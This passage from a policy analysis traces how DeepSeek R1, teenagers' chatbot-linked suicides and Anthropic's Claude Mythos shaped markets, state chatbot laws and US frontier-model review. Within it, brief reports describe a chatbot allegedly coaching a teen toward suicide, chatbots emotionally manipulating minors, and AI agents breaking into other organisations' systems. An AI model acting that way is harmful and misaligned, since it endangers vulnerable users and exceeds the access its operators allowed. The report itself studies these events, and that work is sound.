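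Investors were slow to react. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December, and share prices hardly moved when R1 came out. They fell between January 24 and 27, after analysts wrote about the model and DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. On January 27 Nvidia lost 17 per cent of its value, or $593 billion, which Economy Middle East describes as a record one-day loss for any company. US stocks lost about $1 trillion in total, according to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025).

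Investors sold because they expected companies that could train a frontier model this cheaply to need far fewer chips. So far, companies have needed more chips, because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

### What Washington made of it

Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries" and said they needed to focus on "competing to win". He also called it a positive development, since American companies might learn to spend less. David Sacks, his AI adviser, claimed it proved Trump was right to revoke Biden's order, because China did not impose similar restrictions on its companies. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) notes that China had in fact recently adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies.

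Other officials blamed leaky export controls. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators on January 29 that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls, and promised a "very strong" response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn't 'Above Board'* (2025). Five days later, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called DeepSeek "an export control failure" in a letter to Lutnick published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). They asked him to restrict the H20, the strongest AI chip Nvidia could still legally sell to China, and to act against smuggling. They also wanted him to strengthen the "diffusion rule", a set of worldwide limits on chip exports that Biden's officials had published in January.

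The shock did not change Trump's hands-off approach to rules on American AI developers. The law firm Mintz had thought it might make him reconsider, and wrote in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda* (Mintz, 2025) that it "changes the equation". The discussion in Washington was mostly about competition and chips, although a powerful model that anyone can download also raises safety problems, since its developer cannot take back the copies.

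### Which policies DeepSeek caused

Some of the policies associated with the DeepSeek shock came before it. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres, on January 21. Two days later, Trump signed an order calling for a plan to maintain American dominance in AI. R1 was already public, but the market had not yet fallen and few politicians were talking about the model. The shock may have strengthened support for these policies.

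The restriction on the H20 is a better candidate, though the evidence is mixed even there. On April 9, *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported that officials had spent months preparing the restriction. According to its sources, the White House had put it on hold after Nvidia's chief executive attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club and the company promised to invest in American data centres. But that same day the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the chip, as *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, 2025) reported the following week.

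Warren and Hawley therefore got one of their demands within ten weeks. But according to Nvidia, the government's stated reason was that Chinese buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer, a concern that dates from 2022. The months of preparation may also have begun before January 27. DeepSeek's success probably added to the political pressure, and it certainly increased Chinese demand for the H20. Chinese technology companies bought $16 billion worth of the chips in the first three months of the year, partly because they expected a ban.

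The restriction didn't last. S&P Global reported that the government assured Nvidia in July that it would grant the licences, and that lawmakers objected to the reversal. In December Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. The administration had already abandoned the diffusion rule in May.

Congress responded mostly with arguments. On April 16, the day after Nvidia disclosed the H20 restriction, the House Select Committee on China published a report in which it called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Mintz summarises the report's two recommendations as tighter export controls and preparation for "strategic surprise" from advanced AI. In a January 2026 letter about Nvidia's dealings with DeepSeek, the committee's chairman still cited the case as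 a reason to strictly enforce the conditions on H200 sales.

Some smaller responses are easier to trace. Taiwan barred government employees from using DeepSeek within two weeks of R1's release, saying it could expose sensitive data to China. American companies also began releasing more models for anyone to download, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. Google released the first of its Gemma models in February 2024, before R1, though Taboga counts the Gemma models as part of this response.

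### Surprise and explanation

Both reactions began when a wide audience noticed the technology, well after specialists could have known about it. Developers had been using the same kind of model for two years before ChatGPT's release, and investors ignored DeepSeek's training costs for a month. The size of a reaction therefore seems to depend more on how many people are surprised at once than on how much the technology has advanced.

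The explanation that people accept then helps to decide what they do. A later Chinese model gives some evidence for this. In July 2026 the company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which was also close to the frontier but cost much more to use than R1 had. Taboga compares how prices moved around the two releases:

| | DeepSeek R1 (January 24–27, 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 15–17, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
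| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

Investors had taken R1 to mean that AI needed fewer chips, so they sold Nvidia shares. Kimi K3 came with no such claim and looked more like a new competitor to companies selling similar models. In Taboga's comparison, two of Kimi K3's Chinese rivals had the largest losses.

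The same figures are some evidence against the idea that surprise determines the size of the reaction. By 2026 investors knew that Chinese companies could get close to the frontier, so Kimi K3 should have surprised them less than DeepSeek did, yet the broad indices fell by the same amount. Other news may explain this. Taboga warns that the second period also included a general fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran, and does not try to separate their effects.

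The contrast between government responses in 2023 and 2025 fits the same pattern. Scientists and company heads had presented ChatGPT as an early sign of a dangerous technology, and governments responded with testing and rules. American officials saw DeepSeek as a rival using American chips to catch up, and talked about winning, much as they had after Sputnik. Companies responded more similarly to the two events. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI less than two months after ChatGPT's release, so the surprise that led to new safety rules also sped up AI development.

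With only two cases, we can't separate the effect of how people explained each surprise from the effect of who was in power. Biden was president during the response to ChatGPT and Trump during the response to DeepSeek, and Trump had decided to revoke the safety order before he had any reason to think about DeepSeek. Officials also tend to favour explanations that support what they already want, as Sacks did.

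The decisions on chips are a slightly better test, because Trump made all of them. In April 2025 his administration restricted the H20 because of what China might build with it. According to a source in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), by December he had concluded that the Chinese company Huawei already offered AI systems comparable to those built on the stronger H200, so selling the H200 carried less risk. Both the policy and the account of China's abilities had changed. But Nvidia had been pressing for permission to sell its chips, and the explanation may have come after the decision.

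## Chatbots and teenagers' deaths: harm to named victims and quick, narrow laws

ChatGPT and DeepSeek surprised people with what a new model could do or how little it cost. In 2025, the deaths of American teenagers opened a window for action without any capability jump. Chatbots that imitate a friend or partner were already ordinary consumer products. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) cites a survey by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used one.

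### Two lawsuits and a Senate hearing

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. She argued that the company had drawn her son in with addictive design and inappropriate material.

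In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had taken his own life that April at age 16. In *Written Testimony* to the Senate, Raine (2025) said that ChatGPT had spent months coaching Adam towards suicide. Unlike Character.AI's characters, ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant, so the danger extended beyond products sold as companions.

Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 16, 2025, with a third parent who appeared as Jane Doe. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes the hearing as Congress's first major one on chatbot safety. Technology companies declined to send anyone. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that another family sued Character.AI that day over the suicide of their 13-year-old child.

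Character.AI and its co-defendants settled with Garcia in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

It is also unclear how chatbots affect suicide overall. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that studies data protection, cites a Stanford study in which 3 per cent of young adults using a companion chatbot said it had temporarily stopped their suicidal thoughts. This doesn't contradict the parents' accounts, but legislators were responding to particular deaths, much as they do after mass shootings, rather than to an estimate of the total harm.

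### The first responses

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test for and limit their chatbots' harm to children. The companies included Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. All three commissioners voted for the inquiry, but FTC (2025) describes it as a study under a power that has no specific law-enforcement purpose. The inquiry required the companies to hand over information but not to change anything.

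Just before the Senate hearing, OpenAI promised to try to detect which users were minors and to let parents set hours when a teenager could not use ChatGPT, according to FOX 13's *Parents testify before Congress about the danger of artificial intelligence*. In later answers to senators, Raine cited a *Washington Post* columnist who had got past the new parental controls within minutes. Character.AI went further that autumn and stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

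On October 13, about seven weeks after the Raines sued, California Governor Newsom signed SB 243, the first state law on companion chatbots with protections specifically for minors. State Senator Steve Padilla had introduced the bill on January 30, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and before Adam Raine died, so Adam's death did not prompt it, though the timing of the signing might suggest otherwise. Garcia campaigned with Padilla and testified for the bill at several hearings.

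Adam's death probably helped the bill in its final stage. Senator Steve Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about the death in August, and the next month the bill passed by 59 votes to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*. With margins that wide, the bill might well have passed anyway.

The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), sets a few specific duties. A company must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must have a published procedure for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures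 against sexual content. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Two stricter proposals failed. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 243 before it passed. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm and other dangerous behaviour. He said the bill might amount to a total ban.

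### States, courts and Congress in 2026

Five states enacted chatbot laws in 2025. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists laws enacted in 15 states by August 2026. In *Chatbot laws*, Eichen and Leong (2026) compared 12 state laws, one still awaiting a signature, and found that all combined a short set of rules for every user with extra protections for minors.

On September 10, Newsom signed Adam's Law, a much stronger successor to SB 243. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). Companies must also verify users' ages and can be liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, including emotional manipulation.

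New York followed on October 28. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that the state's new law bars companion chatbots from using a dozen defined features with children. For example, a chatbot may not suggest that it has feelings or a real relationship with the child, or encourage the child to keep secrets.

State attorneys general used laws they already had. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states did so on October 14. The eight accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe and of collecting children's data without proper consent, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. Private lawsuits also continued, including one that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, filed that month over the death of a 15-year-old.

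Congress has been slower. On April 30, with bereaved parents in the room, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act, by 22 votes to 0 according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and make some harms to them a crime. On June 29, the House passed a different package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It covers social media and games as well as chatbots, and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. In August, a Senate committee unanimously approved its own main bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). In late October, Levy described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

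### Why the states moved quickly

The deaths gave legislators identifiable victims, whose parents could describe what had happened and ask for something specific. The parents repeatedly testified in state legislatures and in Washington and attended committee votes, which kept attention on the issue longer than a single news story would have. Because the deaths occurred months apart, they would score poorly on suddenness, one of the eight criteria for a warning shot, but each new lawsuit renewed attention to the same problem.

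Legislators also had an obvious party to regulate, which the negotiators of the pandemic agreement did not. Families had records of the conversations, and each chatbot had a known operator on whom the laws could place duties. Legislators could therefore agree on a remedy without settling how much a chatbot had contributed to any one death.

Legislators could use familiar tools from child protection. Federal law already restricted the collection of children's data, and state consumer-protection laws already covered misleading claims about safety. Years of campaigning over social media had produced draft rules on age checks, parental controls and addictive design. At the GUARD Act vote, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that Congress had learned from social media not to rely on companies to regulate themselves, according to his office.

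Chatbot bills also had support in both parties, which regulation of frontier models often lacked. Democrats introduced 53 per cent of the chatbot bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), and Republicans 46 per cent. Many people expected child safety laws to be exempt in practice from President Trump's order against state AI laws, although JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) described a possible first test of that assumption in February.

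Finally, legislators could pass SB 243 without appropriating any money. Companies pay to comply, injured people enforce the law by suing, and an existing state suicide-prevention office receives the reports. Biden's pandemic plan, by contrast, required Congress to spend heavily on preventing a disaster that might not come for decades.

The House and Senate disagree mainly over a "duty of care", which would make online platforms responsible for preventing harms to children such as depression and eating disorders. Only the Senate bill includes it. A version of that bill passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but still hasn't become law. Sympathetic victims and support in both parties were evidently not enough once the proposal threatened a large industry with open-ended liability and raised objections about free speech.

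### One use and one group of users

The laws are narrow because they regulate a chatbot's relationship with a person, usually a child. SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for customer service, research or technical help, and many chatbots in video games. Most of its duties concern self-harm, sexual content or reminders that the chatbot isn't human. It doesn't address whether a model can write malicious software or act against its developer's instructions.

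According to Eichen and Leong, the laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are broader, covering any publicly available AI service that mainly simulates human conversation, but they impose much the same duties. A company can avoid some of the rules by excluding children. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that Anthropic negotiated its way out of Adam's Law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

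Even within these limits, nobody yet knows how well the laws protect teenagers. SB 243 doesn't require companies to report on crisis referrals until July 2027, so California replaced much of its approach before it had any of that data. The law also calls for "evidence-based" methods of measuring suicidal thoughts but doesn't define those methods. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that companies may have to analyse and keep sensitive conversations to comply, which could make safety conflict with privacy.

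### Whether narrow laws help broader ones

Narrow laws like these could make broad regulation of AI easier to achieve, because legislators learn how to write rules for AI, officials get practice in enforcing them and companies get used to complying. Padilla predicted that SB 243 would become "the bedrock for further regulation". The laws could also make broad regulation less likely, because legislators have limited time and political capital, and passing a popular law about children lets them say they have dealt with AI.

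Within child protection, the evidence so far supports the hopeful reading. Oregon and Washington built on SB 243 and went beyond disclosures to regulate how companies design chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026). California itself went from requiring reminders to requiring age checks and widening liability within a year. Legislators also restored the audit requirement they had dropped in 2025. Levy reports that chatbot legislation Newsom signed in September 2026 requires companies to assess risks to children and submit to an independent audit.

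OpenAI also changed its behaviour. In 2025 it favoured a federal moratorium on state AI laws, but a year later it helped shape and publicly supported Adam's Law. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company can support rules for teenagers, which it expects to survive anyway, while opposing rules on how it trains its models. Supporting the rules also gives it some influence over the details.

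A few signs suggest benefits beyond child protection. The eight states' lawsuits, mainly about consumer safety and children, also cite OpenAI's admissions about AI agents and an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Iowa brought a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Lawyers who had prepared a case about one kind of harm could add another when it appeared. But adding a claim to a lawsuit is much easier than passing a law, and these claims have not yet succeeded.

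The child-safety coalition has also protected the states' freedom to regulate. The KIDS Act lets states pass stricter rules for children, and the House left out language that would have overridden state AI laws more generally. A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general still objected that the bill could limit their power to enforce stronger protections, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). If states keep that freedom, they can also use it to regulate frontier models.

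The clearest evidence for the pessimistic reading is that in October 2025 Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed the stricter AB 1064. Having a milder law to sign surely made the veto easier to defend. Some senators feared the same thing at the federal level. Maria Cantwell opposed the House's KIDS Act because she didn't want a weak bill with an appealing title to make people "think somebody's done something". Mary Graw Leary, a law professor quoted in Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), went further and said the bill would shield social media companies in court. But the competing proposals in both disputes were about children, so they show that a mild law can displace a strict one on the same subject, not that it can displace a law on frontier models.

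California is a counterexample to that larger claim. Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, two weeks before he signed SB 243, so the legislature had time for both. But California is only one state, with an unusually strong interest in technology, so it can't settle the matter. A better test would compare states that passed chatbot laws with similar states that didn't, to see whether the first group was more likely to regulate frontier models afterwards. Even that comparison would be biased towards the hopeful reading, because legislatures keen to regulate AI will tend to pass both kinds of law.

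On balance, narrow laws seem to help when someone returns to strengthen them, as Padilla did in California. There is little evidence so far that they either prevent broader rules or lead to them. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who worked together on the GUARD Act, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that a wider panic about AI had brought the parties together.

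## Claude Mythos in 2026: a capability jump that changed US policy

The chatbot laws followed the deaths of teenagers whose parents could name the product involved, but the biggest change in US policy on frontier models began with Claude Mythos, which most people weren't allowed to use. On March 20, 2026, the White House was still asking Congress not to create an AI regulator. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had forced one company to switch off two models, and a second company had restricted a launch at the government's request.

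### A model that finds flaws in software

The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. Although Mythos was a general-purpose model, it was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that can let an attacker break into a system. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* later put the total in the tens of thousands.

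This ability lets a program's owner find and repair a flaw, but an attacker who finds the flaw first can exploit it. Anthropic therefore gave a small group of organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software (Anthropic, 2026). *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that Anthropic also offered $100 million in credits for using the model.

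The head start seems to have been useful. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) says that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used the private version to find and patch flaws before anyone could exploit them. It suggests that such defenders may have needed only a few weeks.

### Approval before release

Some companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure, and officials began discussing restrictions. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

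Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, wanted to go much further, proposing that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do for the Food and Drug Administration. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a drug is a fixed compound with a known formula, while a model's behaviour depends on later training, its users and the other systems it connects to. Researchers still disagree about how to test for many of the possible harms. These are good reasons to doubt that a single round of tests could settle whether a model is safe, but not reasons to skip testing.

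By the second half of May, Trump had an executive order ready to sign. He postponed the ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a revised version on June 2, less than two weeks later.

The delay left most of the order unchanged. The revised version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, reportedly after lobbying, and Just Security notes that it added a clause saying the order creates no mandatory scheme. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary opposing the order, found the text otherwise almost identical to the leaked draft. It still called the order a fairly major win for the administration officials who worried about safety.

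Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". The 30-day review comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, and public release could be considerably later. Many reports instead described it as a review before public release.

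Much of the rest concerns defence. The White House gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems and helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate searching for vulnerabilities and distributing patches.

### Nineteen days without Fable

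By June Anthropic had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a publicly available derivative that the company said had stronger safeguards. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. Such a letter applies to one named company, so the department did not have to write a general rule or consult the public.

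The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that access ended late that Friday. The European Union had been offered Mythos only days earlier, after weeks of negotiations.

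According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the immediate cause was a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had identified. Anthropic argued that many openly available models had the same weakness. If so, withdrawing two models did little to keep the underlying ability from attackers.

The government began to relent on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, as MLex's *Anthropic cleared to redeploy Mythos 5 to certain US organizations* (2026) reported. The same day, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners instead of the public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as not wanting this kind of process to "become the long-term default".

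Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on June 30, and both models returned the next day after a 19-day absence. In exchange, Anthropic added safeguards and agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by July 8, according to a news report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

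### Why Mythos moved officials

Researchers and company heads had warned about dangerous AI abilities for years, and the Trump administration had mostly dismissed the warnings. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Will Rinehart (2026) recalls telling someone in national security that he had worked on AI policy for nearly a decade. The person replied, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." That is an exaggeration, given what governments did in 2023, but it suggests that Mythos reached a different audience.

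Security officials were well placed to understand the news because their agencies break into and defend computer systems. Anthropic's engineers have reportedly helped the NSA use Mythos against adversaries. The executive branch can also use its legal powers over exports and national security without a vote in Congress, as Biden's officials had done with chips.

Other people could also check Anthropic's claims. When a model reports a flaw in a browser, the browser's developers can try to reproduce it. Earlier warnings that AI would help people make pathogens were much harder to verify. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos sound powerful, so it mattered that other large companies repeated the warning after using it. They weren't fully independent, since Anthropic had chosen them and was subsidising their use of the model, but a bank or a software company gains little from announcing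 that its systems are easier to attack.

The threat also extended to institutions that any government wants to protect. Every member of Congress represents places with banks, hospitals and a water supply, and the order named community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities. The order also made the Treasury responsible for the clearinghouse, although it had not been an obvious choice to handle AI policy. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser and a frequent critic of AI "doomers", conceded that the cyber risks from Mythos were "more on the real side".

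Mythos had all of these advantages at once, so we can't tell from this case which one mattered most. A future model that lacked some of them would be better evidence, such as one that alarmed biologists but didn't threaten banks, or one whose abilities nobody outside the company could test.

Commerce's harsh treatment of Anthropic on June 12 may partly reflect the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The two had been at odds since February, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no US company had received before. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suspect that approval may depend on good relations with the government at least as much as on safety. The dispute does less to explain the June 2 order, which applies to every developer, or the request to OpenAI, which had signed a contract with the Pentagon during the dispute.

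### Commerce, the intelligence agencies and industry's allies

At least three groups inside or close to the administration wanted different things. Officials and donors with ties to Silicon Valley wanted as little regulation as possible. The intelligence agencies had the expertise to judge hacking tools and were used to working in secret. The Commerce Department already housed the government's main AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute.

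In May, Commerce seemed to be in the lead because it had signed the testing agreements. The June 2 order instead put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge of designing the tests and the voluntary framework, and gave Commerce only a consulting role. Industry's allies got the shorter review and the disclaimer.

Ten days later, Commerce acted alone. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions on Anthropic and did not have to. The department may have been trying to regain influence it had lost, but there is no direct evidence of that motive.

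The episode did show that the disclaimer offered little protection. It didn't stop a department from requiring a licence under another law, and export law gave Lutnick a way to do that. When a window for action opens, negotiators often concentrate on the new text, but in this case the strongest power came from an older law that the text didn't mention.

Industry's allies did better with the finished framework. The order's wording covers AI models in general, but the framework applies only to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models already released. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run such models, took part in the White House meetings about the framework. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met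 Trump and Lutnick the week before. The timing suggests that Nvidia may have influenced the exemption, although the administration already favoured open models before Mythos.

The administration has not settled how to divide power over the reviews. According to Axios, officials from several parts of the administration will carry them out, with no single office in charge. Leicht and Phillips-Robins would prefer to start with voluntary reviews through CAISI, because it has AI expertise that most agencies lack and cooperates with the companies. They fear that without a capable civilian body, decisions will fall to intelligence agencies that tend towards secrecy and central control.

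### Licensing, volatility or a new order

Many commentators think the voluntary scheme is no longer voluntary. Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress describes it as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He argues that the president now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it, all without explicit authority from Congress. Conner made the argument at greater length for the Center.

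Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. But the two camps want different remedies. Conner would have Congress create a legal power to restrict models temporarily, with disclosure and court review. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, favors letting standards emerge from companies' experience and warns that licensing can protect established firms from new competitors.

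For Anthropic, "licensing" was literally accurate between June 12 and June 30. OpenAI received only a request, but refusing would have been risky because a competitor had just lost two products. In June, neither company had the published criteria or the chance to appeal that an ordinary licensing system provides. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing, an arbitrary system applied after the fact, but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

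*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, doubts that any of this improved security. It argues that unpredictable decisions confuse markets and weaken cooperation with allies. It also points out that holding a model back just before release does not slow development of the next one. Its best evidence is that the ban on foreign access shut out defenders and safety institutes in friendly countries, who could have used the models to find and fix flaws.

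That verdict is a little too harsh. The controls did lead Anthropic to add safeguards and accept continuing duties, and the June order started a good deal of useful defensive work. But the government might have secured the same promises by negotiating while the models stayed online. A 19-day ban was a damaging way to get them, and it gives other companies a reason to keep quiet. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a developer that discovers a dangerous biological ability in its next model may hesitate to tell an administration that could respond by shutting the model down.

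Rinehart, who also writes for the American Enterprise Institute, believes that Mythos ended an era in which companies could train a model, test it and release it freely. He argues that they are still formally free to do so, but increasingly only if they meet standards that officials devise in secret. He published this on July 15, two weeks after the controls ended, so it was partly a forecast. It has held up reasonably well, since the government finished its framework on time and companies have attended briefings on it, but the secrecy makes it hard to know how much the framework constrains anyone.

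### A framework the public cannot read

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework had been ready by its deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) both reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained or when companies would begin to use it. Officials took selected companies through the framework the next day. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), researchers, US allies and companies that weren't invited would have to guess at the details.

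Most of what is known about the framework comes from leaks. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, a model must stay in a high-security environment with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

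That last preference makes reviews more realistic, because officials test something close to what the public will get. It also means a company may have been using a model internally for some time before the government sees it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks could come from such internal use, which a review focused on release would miss.

Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies outside the briefings would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Officials planned a public event to promote the framework later in August, but CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't published it. By then several AI companies' agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so more people wanted to know about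 the government's main safety policy.

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7, then sued, announcing the lawsuit in early September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). On October 30, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. The government refused despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

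Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models officials have reviewed or whether they have delayed any, unless a company discloses it, as OpenAI did in June. A smooth release could mean that the model passed a demanding test, that it passed an easy one, or that its developer never took part.

Anthropic's own program, Project Glasswing, began as an emergency measure for one model and a dozen organisations. It now covers several of the company's models, including Mythos 5.1, and security teams can apply for three levels of access. Anthropic has made restricted release part of its ordinary business, and this arrangement may outlast the government's scheme because it doesn't depend on who is president.

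### Chinese models and the limits of a voluntary deal

Both sides of the argument in Washington cited China. Some officials wanted to keep the strongest American models away from Chinese users, while critics of the restrictions, including RANE, warned that delaying American releases could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

The framework does little about Chinese models because it relies on developers willing to cooperate with the US government. Many of China's best models are also open, so users can download them and remove the safeguards. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two of the most advanced Chinese model families.

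An agreement with China could in principle cover what a voluntary American scheme cannot. In June Anthropic repeated its call for a global pause in AI development, but the Trump administration would not accept it. In July Chatham House saw promising signs of talks between the US and Chinese governments, but thought their competition over AI would make it hard to agree on safety.

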